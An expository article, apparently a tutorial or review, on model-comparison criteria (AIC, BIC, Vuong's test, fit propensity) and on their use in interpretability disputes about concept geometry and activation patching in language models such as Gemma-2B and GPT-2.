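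The choice of random data also matters. Bader and Moshagen used only positive correlations and dropped any matrix on which one of the models failed to converge, which excluded 78 percent of matrices in the condition with 30 variables. Bonifay and colleagues allowed negative correlations and kept the software's last attempt even when it had not converged. Tests of mental ability almost always correlate positively, so Bader and Moshagen's data are probably more relevant to choosing between models of intelligence, though this doesn't justify discarding so many matrices.

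### AIC, BIC and Vuong's test

Suppose 500 people take a set of tests. A higher-order model has 30 parameters and a log-likelihood of −5,000, and a bifactor model has 38 parameters and a log-likelihood of −4,990. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the fitted model gives to the data, so higher is better. Two common criteria subtract a penalty for parameters, and lower values are better:

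AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2k

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k × ln N

Here k is the number of parameters and N the number of people. With N = 500, ln N is 6.21.

| | Higher-order | Bifactor |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −5,000 | −4,990 |
| Parameters | 30 | 38 |
| AIC | 10,060 | 10,056 |
| BIC | 10,186 | 10,216 |

AIC is 4 points lower for the bifactor model, but BIC is 30 points lower for the higher-order model. Because the higher-order model is nested in the bifactor model, the two can also be compared with a chi-square difference test. The test statistic, twice the difference in log-likelihood, is 20 with 8 degrees of freedom. If the higher-order model were true, a statistic at least this large would occur in about 1 percent of samples, so the test rejects the higher-order model.

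AIC and BIC disagree because they measure different things. AIC estimates how well each fitted model would predict a new sample. A needless parameter raises the log-likelihood by half a point on average in the sample used for fitting, and lowers it by about half a point in a new sample of the same size. The bifactor model's eight extra parameters therefore inflate its log-likelihood lead by about 8 points, and subtracting 8 from the observed lead of 10 leaves 2.

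BIC approximates the Bayesian evidence that Kumar and colleagues used for shapes. Under BIC's assumptions about plausible parameter values, a lead of 30 means the data are about three million times more probable under the higher-order model. Given the same table, a researcher who wants to predict scores could reasonably choose the bifactor model, while one who is testing a theory would keep the higher-order model.

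BIC can also favor a different model as the sample grows. Chance alone would give a chi-square difference of 8, so the other 12 points estimate the bifactor model's real advantage in a sample of 500 people. If that advantage grew in proportion to the sample, BIC would start to favor the bifactor model at about 2,200 people. This is why BIC favored the wrong model in Greene and colleagues' largest samples.

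Cross-validation measures prediction directly. The researcher fits each model to part of the sample, fixes all the parameters and tests the model on the rest. This guards against fitting noise, but it would not have helped with Greene and colleagues' cross-loading, which was in the population. A bifactor model that absorbed the cross-loading would also have predicted new people better. To expose the problem, a researcher would have to change the set of measures, as Watts and colleagues did.

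None of these criteria says whether a lead could be due to chance when the models aren't nested. Vuong's test does, and Merkle, You and Preacher adapted it for structural equation models in 2016. For each person i, let dᵢ be the log-likelihood of that person's answers under one fitted model minus the log-likelihood under the other. The test has two steps:

1. Test whether the variance of dᵢ is zero. If two models make identical predictions in the population, they give every person the same likelihood. If the test can't rule this out, the data do not distinguish the models, and the researcher stops.
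2. Otherwise, for models that aren't nested, compute z = Σdᵢ / (s√N), where s is the standard deviation of dᵢ. A value beyond about ±2 favors one of the models.

Suppose the two models in the table were not nested, and s was 0.3. Then z = 10 / (0.3 × √500) = 1.5, so the lead of 10 would not be significant. With AIC's penalty, the lead falls to 2 and z to 0.3. With BIC's penalty, the lead becomes −14.9 and z becomes −2.2, which favors the model with 30 parameters.

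Greene and colleagues tried the test with the AIC and BIC penalties. With the AIC penalty, it never identified correlated factors as closer to the truth. With the BIC penalty, it did well when the complication had a strength of 0.1 but got worse from 0.3 upward.

### Risky tests against similar models

In 2002 Meehl and Waller proposed testing a model instead by whether it predicts correlations that were not used to estimate its parameters, and does so better than similar models. In the earlier example of a chain from sleep to mood to exercise, the correlations were 0.6 between sleep and mood, 0.5 between mood and exercise, and 0.34 between sleep and exercise. The first two correlations give the coefficients, and the chain predicts 0.30 for the third, an error of 0.04. Meehl and Waller generated the similar models by deleting one path from the original and adding another, and ranked the original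 among them by the size of its error.

In their first example, the original model had an error of 0.10 and the five alternatives had errors between 0.32 and 0.59. MacCallum, Browne and Preacher praised the principle in *Comments on the Meehl–Waller (2002) Procedure for Appraisal of Path Analysis Models* but raised several objections.

One objection is that researchers can often choose which correlations to hold back. For the original model, another valid choice gave an error of 0.34, slightly worse than the best alternative's 0.32. In every case that MacCallum and colleagues examined, Meehl and Waller's rule gave the smallest valid error available. The chain shows how this can happen. Holding back the correlation between sleep and mood means predicting it as 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, an error of 0.08. This error is the gap of 0.04 divided by 0.5, and dividing a gap by a correlation always makes it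 larger. Meehl and Waller's result still holds in their example, because even the original model's larger error was smaller than almost all of the alternatives' errors.

A more serious objection is that the test may involve only a small part of a model. In that example, the original model's error depended on just one of its four coefficients, and one alternative's error depended on a different coefficient. Comparing the two errors therefore did not test the rest of either model.

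The procedure can also rank equivalent models differently. MacCallum and colleagues applied it to two equivalent models that differed in the direction of one arrow. Both had an error of 0.44, but the delete-and-add rule produced different rivals for each, so one ranked at 0.33 and the other at 0.50. These objections don't rule out testing a model against its close rivals, but researchers should choose rivals that represent real alternatives and report results for every valid choice of held-back data.

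### Counting values, not prompts

The first difficulty in applying BIC to a neural network is deciding what to count as N. A researcher can run any number of prompts about the days of the week, but there are only seven days. Similarly, Kantamneni and Tegmark's 10,000 possible addition problems give only 100 different activations at the first number.

Suppose adding one parameter to a shape raises the log-likelihood by 1 across those 100 activations. Twice that is 2, less than BIC's penalty of ln 100 = 4.6, so BIC favors the simpler shape. If the researcher instead counts every number 100 times, twice the improvement becomes 200, while the penalty rises only to ln 10,000 = 9.2. BIC then overwhelmingly favors the more complicated shape, although the data contain no new information. Treating thousands of correlated coordinates as independent has a similar effect.

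When the text before the number varies, the activations vary too, so extra prompts give a more precise average for each value, but they don't add values. For a question about shape, N should usually be the number of values, with the prompts as repeated measurements of each. Cross-validation should also hold out whole values, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did when they tested their helix on numbers left out of the fit. With the days of the week, a researcher could fit an evenly spaced circle to six days and predict where the seventh will fall. If the days were equidistant from one another, the other six would not help predict where on the circle the seventh belongs.

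Vuong's first step is also useful here. The smooth ring and the seven discrete states give the same likelihood to the averages for the seven days, so the researcher would know to collect data from between the days.

The idea of fit propensity also applies to geometric shapes, but shuffling the values corrects only for the number of functions in a shape, not for their form. If a shape is a weighted sum of p functions, each with an average of zero, it captures on average p/(n − 1) of the variance in n shuffled values, whatever the functions are. With 100 numbers, the helix's eight functions would capture 8.1 percent and the nine terms of a polynomial 9.1 percent. To compare forms, a researcher should fit both shapes to random smooth curves, because neighboring numbers tend to have similar activations and a flexible smooth shape may fit any such curve well.

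The bifactor dispute also suggests that the ribbon may have fit better than the single-period helix without being the right shape either. Researchers can check whether the ribbon's extra flexibility describes anything the network uses by removing only what the ribbon adds to the helix and seeing whether the output changes.

### Control tasks and description length

Researchers who use probes have developed their own ways to account for flexibility. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks. To test a probe for parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that linear probes tended to be more selective than similarly accurate probes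 with hidden layers.

For the days of the week, a control task could assign each day a random place on the circle. A linear projection of the averages for the seven days fits every assignment perfectly, so its selectivity is zero. A careful study would use both a control task, which tests the probe's capacity to memorize, and an untrained network, which shows how much of the result appears without training. The random controls for concept polytopes in the next section serve a similar purpose.

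Voita and Titov proposed a different measure in 2020, based on how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retraining after each block. If a probe gives probability q to the right label, sending that label takes log₂(1/q) bits.

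Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each labeled with a digit from 0 to 9. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to encode. If a probe on one set of activations gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 after training on 100 examples, the total is 100 × 3.32 + 900 × 0.15, or about 470 bits. If a probe on another set needs 500 examples to reach that probability, the total is about 1,740 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the digits are much easier to read from the first set of activations.

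Fit propensity comes from the same theory of description length. Suh and colleagues give one formula that connects them, the normalized maximum likelihood:

NML = (best likelihood on the observed data) / (sum of the best likelihoods on all possible data)

Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) divides a model's best likelihood for the observed data by the sum of its best likelihoods for all possible data, or by an integral if the data are continuous. Suppose the data are the order of the seven days around a circle, which has 360 possibilities. A hypothesis that allows only calendar order gives that order a likelihood of 1 and every other order 0, so its NML for calendar order is 1. A probe that can be adjusted to fit any order has a best likelihood of 1 for all 360, so its NML is 1/360. Both fit calendar order perfectly, but describing the data with the flexible probe takes log₂ 360, or about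 8.5, more bits to specify which order it found.

Selectivity is easier to compute and explain, but it depends on the choice of control task and can change with the size of the probe. Description length accounts for how much data the probe needs, but it also depends on the type of probe and, in the version with blocks, on the order of the examples. It is also less useful when there are few values. For example, if all seven days appear in the first block, the probe can memorize them and compress everything that follows, so the blocks should contain different days. Neither measure shows whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Testing that requires an intervention.

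## Animal categories: right angles and polytopes under random controls

Random controls are also central to a dispute about how language models represent categories such as mammals and birds. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) claims that such categories form a polytope with one corner for each category. It also claims that the vector for a broad concept, such as animal, is at right angles to the difference between a narrower concept and that one, such as mammal minus animal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) objects that both results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

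### Vectors for concepts

Both claims concern the last step of a language model. The model has an unembedding vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. It multiplies its final activation λ(x) for a text x by each of these vectors to get the tokens' logits, and turns the logits into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), summed over all tokens y′

Park and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-2B, a Google model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,048-dimensional vectors. For each concept w, they look for a vector ℓ_w that, when added to the final activation, makes words for w more likely and changes nothing else. Adding the vector for animal should make "dog" and "eagle" more likely relative to "oak", but it should not make "dog" more likely relative to "eagle".

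They prove that a vector with exactly this effect has the same dot product with every animal word and, with a suitable origin, a dot product of 0 with every other word. They then set the vector's length so that the length squared equals the dot product with the animal words. Without a fixed length, subtracting one concept's vector from another's would be meaningless.

The polytope for a set of categories is the region that their vectors enclose. The main orthogonality claim is

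ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

A dog is no more an animal than an eagle is, so going from animal to mammal should add something new without increasing the animal component. It follows that the animal vector is also at right angles to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors.

### Changing angles without changing behavior

The output probabilities cannot show whether two unembedding vectors are at right angles. Take any invertible matrix A and any vector γ₀, and define new coordinates for both spaces:

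g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀)

ℓ(x) = (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x)

Multiplying out gives ℓ(x)·g(y) = λ(x)·γ(y) − λ(x)·γ₀. The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when the model turns logits into probabilities.

For example, suppose two tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and the final activation is (2, 1). The logits are 2 and 3. Let A turn every unembedding (p, q) into (p − q, q). The unembeddings become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. The compensating change to the activation makes it (2, 3), so the logits are still 2 and 3. The same method could make any 2,048 linearly independent unembeddings in Gemma-2B perpendicular to one another.

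*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves an identifiability result for two models that assign the same probabilities to every token after every text. If the two models' vectors have the same number of dimensions, and the vectors of one model vary in every dimension, an invertible linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's. *All or None* (2024) relaxes the conditions on dimension and variation by allowing a looser kind of equivalence. An invertible linear map preserves the corners of a polytope but can change its angles, so the probabilities can support a claim about corners but not a claim about right angles without further assumptions.

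Even this requires the probabilities to match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that two models can have nearly identical probabilities while no linear map comes close to matching their activations. In their construction, both models give the highest probability to the same answers but arrange them differently in space. As the unembeddings get longer, both models put almost all their probability on the top answer, so their probabilities converge while their activations stay just as different.

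Park and colleagues therefore need a reason to prefer one set of coordinates. They want coordinates in which concepts that can vary freely, such as the sex of a person and the language of the text, are at right angles. They call the dot product in these coordinates the causal inner product. To estimate it, they whiten the unembeddings:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ)

Whitening moves the average unembedding to the origin and rescales the space so that the vocabulary's unembeddings vary equally in every direction. Park and colleagues did not tune whitening to make categories perpendicular, which counts in its favor. But when they centered the unembeddings without whitening them, the right angles between parent concepts and child-minus-parent differences disappeared.

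Whitening may still help researchers find meaningful features, although the network computes the same probabilities in whitened and unwhitened coordinates. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that an autoencoder trained on unwhitened unembeddings found completely different features with no coherent meaning.

### Bleggs, rubes and other nonsense

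Golechha and colleagues argue that whitening makes almost any categories look right. They illustrate this with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. They sort the tokens into meaningless categories, calling a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and dividing the bleggs into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c).

They use a + b + c as the vector for blegg, which has the right direction but the wrong length. Its dot product with each blegg is 1, while its squared length is 3, and Park and colleagues' definition requires the two to be equal. With this vector, the orthogonality claim fails, because

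(a + b + c)·(a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2

Multiplying the vector by one third corrects this. The vector (a + b + c)/3 has a dot product of 1/3 with each blegg and a squared length of 3/9, which is also 1/3. Now

ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The other relations hold too. For example, blegg minus rube is perpendicular to lant minus nant. Any other way of sorting the six letters would work equally well, so the objection still applies once the length is right.

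Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors with 2,048 entries are nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine of the angle between two of them, which is 0 for a right angle, has a standard deviation of about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

Golechha and colleagues then ran Park and colleagues' code on other categories. Five nonsense categories, each made of about a hundred unrelated things, produced similar right angles and polytopes. So did animal categories when random numbers replaced the trained unembeddings. They also found that joy looked perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. This example is weaker than the others, because words for joy and sadness both describe emotions and often appear in similar sentences, so a model might well not place them opposite each other.

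The nonsense categories are a serious problem for the polytope account because they form polytopes too. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which almost never happens by chance in 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues prove that categories form a simplex (the simplest kind of polytope, such as a tetrahedron) if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. But it doesn't follow that the model can do this whenever categories form a simplex.

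In Park and colleagues' plots, the words for mammals, birds and fish gather near their own corners, while the rest of the vocabulary stays near the origin. Random vectors can produce the same pattern if the same words are used to find the corners and to draw the plot. If 100 words have unrelated 2048-dimensional whitened vectors, each vector contributes to their average, so the words lie about √(2048/100), or 4.5, standard deviations from the rest of the vocabulary along the direction of that average.

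A fairer test is whether words that were not used to find a corner also lie near it. Park and colleagues ran this test on WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. They kept every concept with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, including the words for its subcategories, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They estimated each concept's vector from 70 percent of its words and projected the other 30 percent onto it. A word should score 1 if it belongs to the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out words scored close to 0.

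The words for a category share a direction in Gemma, while words in nonsense categories would not. This result is evidence for the corners of the polytope but not for its edges and faces, which follow from the definition of a polytope. A set of separate points, one for each category, would pass the same test. None of Park and colleagues' experiments placed an activation on an edge or a face to test whether the model treated it as a mixture of categories.

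### What shuffling does to the right angles

The orthogonality claim needs its own controls. For each WordNet concept, Park and colleagues subtracted the parent's vector from the child's and computed the cosine of the angle between this difference and the parent's vector. The cosine was close to 0 for the real vectors, as they had predicted.

They first compared this with the result for a randomly chosen parent, where the cosine was far from 0. They took this as a sign that the right angles are not merely a product of high dimensions. But if the child c and the random parent p are unrelated and perpendicular, then

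p·(c − p) = 0 − |p|²

which is negative for any p. With vectors of equal length, the cosine is −0.71. Lee and colleagues therefore say that this comparison largely reduces to the trivial fact that a random vector's length isn't zero. It shows that real children are related to their parents, but a child can be related to its parent merely because their vectors come from the same words.

Shuffling the unembeddings among the words tests for this. When Park and colleagues used all the words, the shuffled vectors also gave a cosine close to 0. They explain why with a made-up parent category containing dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist and diamond, and a child category containing the first three. Suppose each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and the words' vectors are unrelated and have the same length. The parent's average then has the same dot product with the child's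 average as with itself, so the difference between the two averages is perpendicular to the parent's, as in the blegg example. The right angles found with all the words are therefore not evidence of structure in the model.

Park and colleagues then drew a separate random 70 percent of the words for each concept, so that the child's words were no longer all among the parent's. The shuffled vectors moved away from a right angle, to a cosine of around −0.2, while the real ones stayed close to 0. Simple arithmetic predicts a shift of about this size. If concept vectors are averages of unrelated word vectors and the child has a share r of the parent's words, the expected cosine is

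−0.3/√(1/r − 0.4)

The parent's average contains all the words in its own sample but only about 70 percent of those in the child's, so it is more similar to itself than to the child. The table compares the cosines expected for shuffled vectors with what Park and colleagues found for the real ones:

| Test | Expected for shuffled vectors | Real vectors |
|---|---|---|
| True parent, all words | 0 | Close to 0 |
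| True parent, separate samples, child has half the words | −0.24 | Close to 0 |
| True parent, separate samples, child has a fifth of the words | −0.14 | Close to 0 |
| Unrelated parent with as many words as the child | −0.71 | Far from 0 |

When the parent is the true one, Gemma's real unembeddings can be distinguished from shuffled ones only with the separate samples. The same pattern appeared for verbs and in LLaMA-3-8B. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that the right angles would appear whatever the words meant.

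But the surviving result is weaker evidence for right angles than it seems. If a category's words share a direction, different samples of them will have similar averages, so using separate samples will hardly change the angle. The test on held-out words had already shown this shared direction.

Averages also make some of the right angles hard to avoid. Suppose an animal category consists of equal numbers of mammals and birds. The average for animal is then halfway between the averages for mammal and bird. If animal is at (1, 0) and mammal is at (1.5, 1), bird has to be at (0.5, −1). The vector from animal to mammal has a cosine of 0.45 with the animal vector, and the vector from animal to bird has the opposite cosine, −0.45. Both angles are right angles only if the mammal and bird averages extend equally far in the direction of animal.

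Park and colleagues also found that cosines for individual concepts are close to 0, so subcategories do seem to extend about equally far. Their method gives less weight to directions in which a category's words vary a lot, so their vectors are not quite averages, and the argument from averages is only approximate for their data.

### Pushing the model from plants to animals

Park and colleagues also tested what happens when they add a concept's direction to the final activation. They took the difference between two broad categories, such as animal minus plant, scaled it to length 1 and added it. They then measured how far this raised the logit of a word in one category relative to a word in another:

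| Direction added | Change between the two broad categories | Change between two narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across pairs of words. The plant-to-animal direction raised animal words by about 5 relative to plant words, while the average difference between mammals and reptiles hardly changed.

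These numbers don't depend on the choice of coordinates, because each one is a change in logits, computed as the dot product of a change in the activation with a difference between two unembeddings. They also don't depend on the prompt, because the final activation cancels out.

The claim that narrower categories stay the same holds only on average. For mammals and reptiles, the change in log odds between two words has a standard deviation of 1.22, and a change of that size multiplies the odds by about 3.4. After whitening, two randomly chosen tokens differ along any direction of length 1 with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The table's figures for narrower categories range from 1.14 to 1.54, so adding the broad direction changes the odds between individual pairs of words in them about as much as between random pairs.

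The large changes between broad categories also need a control. Park and colleagues estimated the directions for this table from all the words, including those they tested. For two nonsense categories of N unrelated words each, the expected change is √(2 × 2048/N), or about 6.4 when N is 100. The nonsense hierarchy of bleggs and rubes also passes, because adding blegg minus rube raises every blegg relative to every rube and leaves the difference between lant and nant exactly the same. Repeating the experiment on held-out words, with shuffled unembeddings as a control, would make its results much easier to interpret.

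### Hierarchy from word statistics

A model could have right angles without any special mechanism for hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) begin by observing that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They measure how much more often two words appear together in Wikipedia than chance would predict, and this measure falls by about 70 percent with each step between the words in the hierarchy.

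They built a set of word vectors from this rule alone. When they applied Park and colleagues' test with separate 70 percent samples, the cosines for true parents were again close to 0, though not exactly 0 even without noise. Shuffled parents gave clearly different values. This undercuts Park and colleagues' explanation more than their measurements. Park and colleagues derived the right angles from the requirement that each concept's vector change one thing and leave the rest alone, but vectors that nobody trained to control anything also pass the test.

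Nava and Wyart's account also predicts that the directions in which the words of a hierarchy vary most will split it from coarse to fine, separating plants from animals before birds from fish. They compared the predicted directions with the actual ones for many small WordNet trees of 15 words each. The match was well above chance in simple word embeddings and in Gemma-2B's unembeddings, with or without whitening. Because the order of splits holds under this change of coordinates, it is a safer description of the model than an angle that doesn't. The match was much weaker, though still above chance, in the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model.

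### Inside the network

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only the final layer, because activations interact directly with the unembeddings only there. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tried their method on the inner layers of two language models, using texts about mathematical concepts such as groups and rings. The cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones, so neither was close to a right angle. The vectors for a concept and its parent were nearly perpendicular, like those of unrelated concepts.

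Unlike the WordNet test, Gangloff's test used separate texts for each concept, so the parent's vector did not automatically include the child's examples. This lack of overlap may be one reason the right angles did not appear, but the layer and the type of concept also differed, so the result doesn't refute the claim about the final layer.

Gangloff's simpler vectors, made by subtracting the average over all concepts without whitening, came closer to Park and colleagues' prediction. If the difference between child and parent were perpendicular to the parent, the child's vector would extend as far in the parent's direction as the parent's own vector does. It extended 72 to 85 percent as far for direct parents and 52 to 59 percent as far for concepts two steps up. But among concepts three or more steps apart, an ancestor scored no higher than an unrelated concept at the same distance. These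 vectors therefore reflected how close two concepts were, but not which one included the other.

The inner layers do contain information about hierarchies. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, fitted linear maps from a concept to its parent, such as from Tokyo to Japan. They then tested the maps on branches of the hierarchy left out of the fit. In four models, the maps gave the right parent 74 to 84 percent of the time. With shuffled parent labels, accuracy fell below 2 percent.

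They also subtracted one parent's direction and added another's, for example to make the model place Paris in Germany instead of France. In Llama 3.1 8B, the new parent became more likely than the old one in 56 percent of cases, compared with 0.14 percent for random directions of the same length. The model can therefore use these directions, but neither experiment required any particular angle between parents and children.

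## Patching a single direction in a name-prediction task

The interventions by Sakata and colleagues show that later layers respond to a direction, but the network may not rely on that direction when nobody intervenes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that swapping a direction between two inputs has the same weakness, because the swap can change the answer exactly as a hypothesis predicts but through a pathway the network does not ordinarily use.

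### The task and its circuit

Their main test is indirect object identification, the kind of name-prediction task that Sutter and colleagues used. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads, the separate units within attention layers.

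"S-Inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. "Name Mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it into the answer.

The signal has two values, so one direction could carry it. To test a direction, Makelov and colleagues copied its value from a sentence that begins with "Mary and John" into the same sentence beginning with "John and Mary". John is the giver in both, so the right answer to both is Mary. But the copied signal points to the name that comes first, which is John in the second sentence, so a successful patch should make the model answer "John".

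### How two useless directions make a working one

Makelov and colleagues show that a patch can succeed along a direction that is the sum of two parts, even though patching either part alone has no effect. The part they call "causally disconnected" tracks the concept, but no later component reads it. The part they call "dormant" could change the output, but it has the same value on every ordinary input, so patching it alone leaves it unchanged. Patching along the sum takes the difference between the two inputs in the disconnected part and spreads it over both parts, which changes the dormant part's value and so can change the output.

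A network with three units is enough to show this. For an input x, the units are (x, x, 0), and the output is the first unit plus twice the third, which equals x. The second unit is disconnected and the third is dormant. Now patch from another input x′ along v = (0, 1, 1)/√2:

1. The two activations have the values x′/√2 and x/√2 along v, so they differ by (x′ − x)/√2.
2. Adding that difference along v changes the activation by (0, (x′ − x)/2, (x′ − x)/2).
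3. The patched activation is (x, (x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2).
4. The output is x + 2(x′ − x)/2 = x′.

With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the patched activation is (1, 3, 2) and the output is 5. The patch succeeds for every pair of inputs, although the first unit, which normally determines the output, keeps its old value (here 1). The problem occurs even though a single direction is far more restricted than the alignment maps that can match a network to any algorithm.

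Language models can contain many such directions in their MLP layers, which process each token position separately. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden units and then multiplies them by a matrix to get 768 outputs, so the matrix ignores at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden units. Makelov and colleagues argue that some of the ignored directions will still track the concept, because the layer computes its hidden units from activations that contain it. Other directions can produce almost any output, including the signal that later heads read. So they expect a misleading direction in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating parts of a circuit, even if the layer plays no role in the task.

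### Splitting the direction

The MLP in layer 8 was a good place to look, because it comes between the two groups of heads and earlier work had found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to train one direction in its hidden units and another in the residual stream (the running total of all components' outputs) at the end of the same layer. The test sentences used new names and a new template.

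They scored each patch by how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names it removed. A score of 100 percent makes the two names equally likely, and 200 percent reverses the original difference. They then split each direction into an ineffective part, which the next matrix maps to zero, and an effective part perpendicular to it, and patched along each separately. If the network normally uses the direction, patching the effective part should score nearly as high as patching the whole direction.

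| What they patched | MLP: score | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: score | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Effective part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Ineffective part | 0% | 0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, about 70 percent of the direction's effect appeared only when the two parts were together. Copying the whole MLP activation slightly raised the model's confidence in the right answer. In the residual stream, the effective part kept most of the effect. Every direction there can affect some later component, so the researchers counted a direction as ineffective if it did not affect where three Name Mover heads attended. This is an approximation, and other heads may account for the remaining 13.9 percent.

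Other checks supported the residual-stream direction. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects where the Name Mover heads attend, and the S-Inhibition heads were the only components whose output along it depended on the order of the names.

The best evidence against the MLP direction comes from a layer with random weights. The researchers trained a direction in this layer's hidden units and patched along it. Each patch changed the random layer's output, and they added that change to the output of the real layer 8. This reduced the logit difference more than patching along the direction in the trained MLP did. The random layer had learned nothing about names, so a successful patch in the real layer is no evidence that training put the signal there.

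Using more dimensions did not help. A 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP scored 62 percent, but its score fell to 17 percent when the researchers patched its effective and ineffective parts as separate directions. The corresponding scores in the residual stream were 190 and 200 percent.

### Changing facts

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed facts in GPT2-XL, a larger model. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained an MLP direction to make the model give one fact's answer to the other's prompt, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The trained directions often succeeded, but their effective parts alone did not, and copying the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

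This may explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to an MLP's output matrix, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with an intervention on one direction. When they removed its ineffective part, the intervention achieved less than 0.1 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact.

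### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such patches exist but reject the label "illusion". They point out that ordinary activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore, and they see no reason why a real representation should avoid those directions. They regard the phenomenon as a fact about distributed representations, in which a concept is spread over many units.

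Wu and colleagues support this with the three-unit network, where everyone agrees that the first unit is a legitimate place to patch. They calculate that patching along its effective part, (0.2, 0, 0.4), keeps only 20 percent of the effect, so the diagnostic would reject a legitimate direction. But the vector they use has a squared length of 0.2, so it copies only a fifth of the difference. Makelov and colleagues rescaled each part to length 1, which restores 100 percent of the effect. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote but say that it would make the loss larger.

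Even with the calculation corrected, the diagnostic doesn't work in this network. The effective part of (0, 1, 1)/√2 points the same way as the first unit's, so this direction also keeps 100 percent of the effect. With only one output, every direction that has any effect passes. The test can be informative in GPT-2 because the matrix has 768 outputs. The result to look at there is the share of the effect that disappears, since even a good direction may have an ineffective part.

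The disagreement is clearer if we describe the three-unit network using the axes (0, 1, 1)/√2, (2, 1, −1)/√6 and (1, −1, 1)/√3. The second is disconnected, because the output ignores it, and the third is dormant, because every ordinary activation is zero along it. The whole signal now passes through (0, 1, 1)/√2, and the original first unit is a mixture of the disconnected and dormant axes. We can call one direction genuine only if we treat the original units as the network's natural parts.

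Makelov and colleagues accept this about their small example. They argue that a similar change of axes in a language model would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream, whereas research on circuits suggests that different components do different jobs. They also find it unlikely that the MLP instead contains two strong name signals that cancel out, partly because random layers give the same result and partly because the signals would have to cancel in many layers.

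### How strong the evidence is

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the experiments found anything worth explaining in the MLP. The patch changed the answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, so they consider the search a failure. They point out that a logit-based score can be large even when behavior hardly changes. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50 percent.

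This warning about the score is fair, but the change in GPT-2 was larger than in that example. The right name's logit is normally about 3.5 higher than the wrong name's, which gives odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7 percent of that gap would reduce the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads normally send the signal together, so a component can matter even if it doesn't flip the answer by itself. A researcher who required high accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction, but one looking for large effects on the logits might have included it in the circuit.

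The objection to the fact experiments is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it could reflect something peculiar to that pair. The experiments also tested an uninteresting algorithm, "return the other prompt's answer". The results show that a patch can mislead, but they give little evidence about how often distributed alignment search would mislead someone who trained it on many facts and tested it on new ones.

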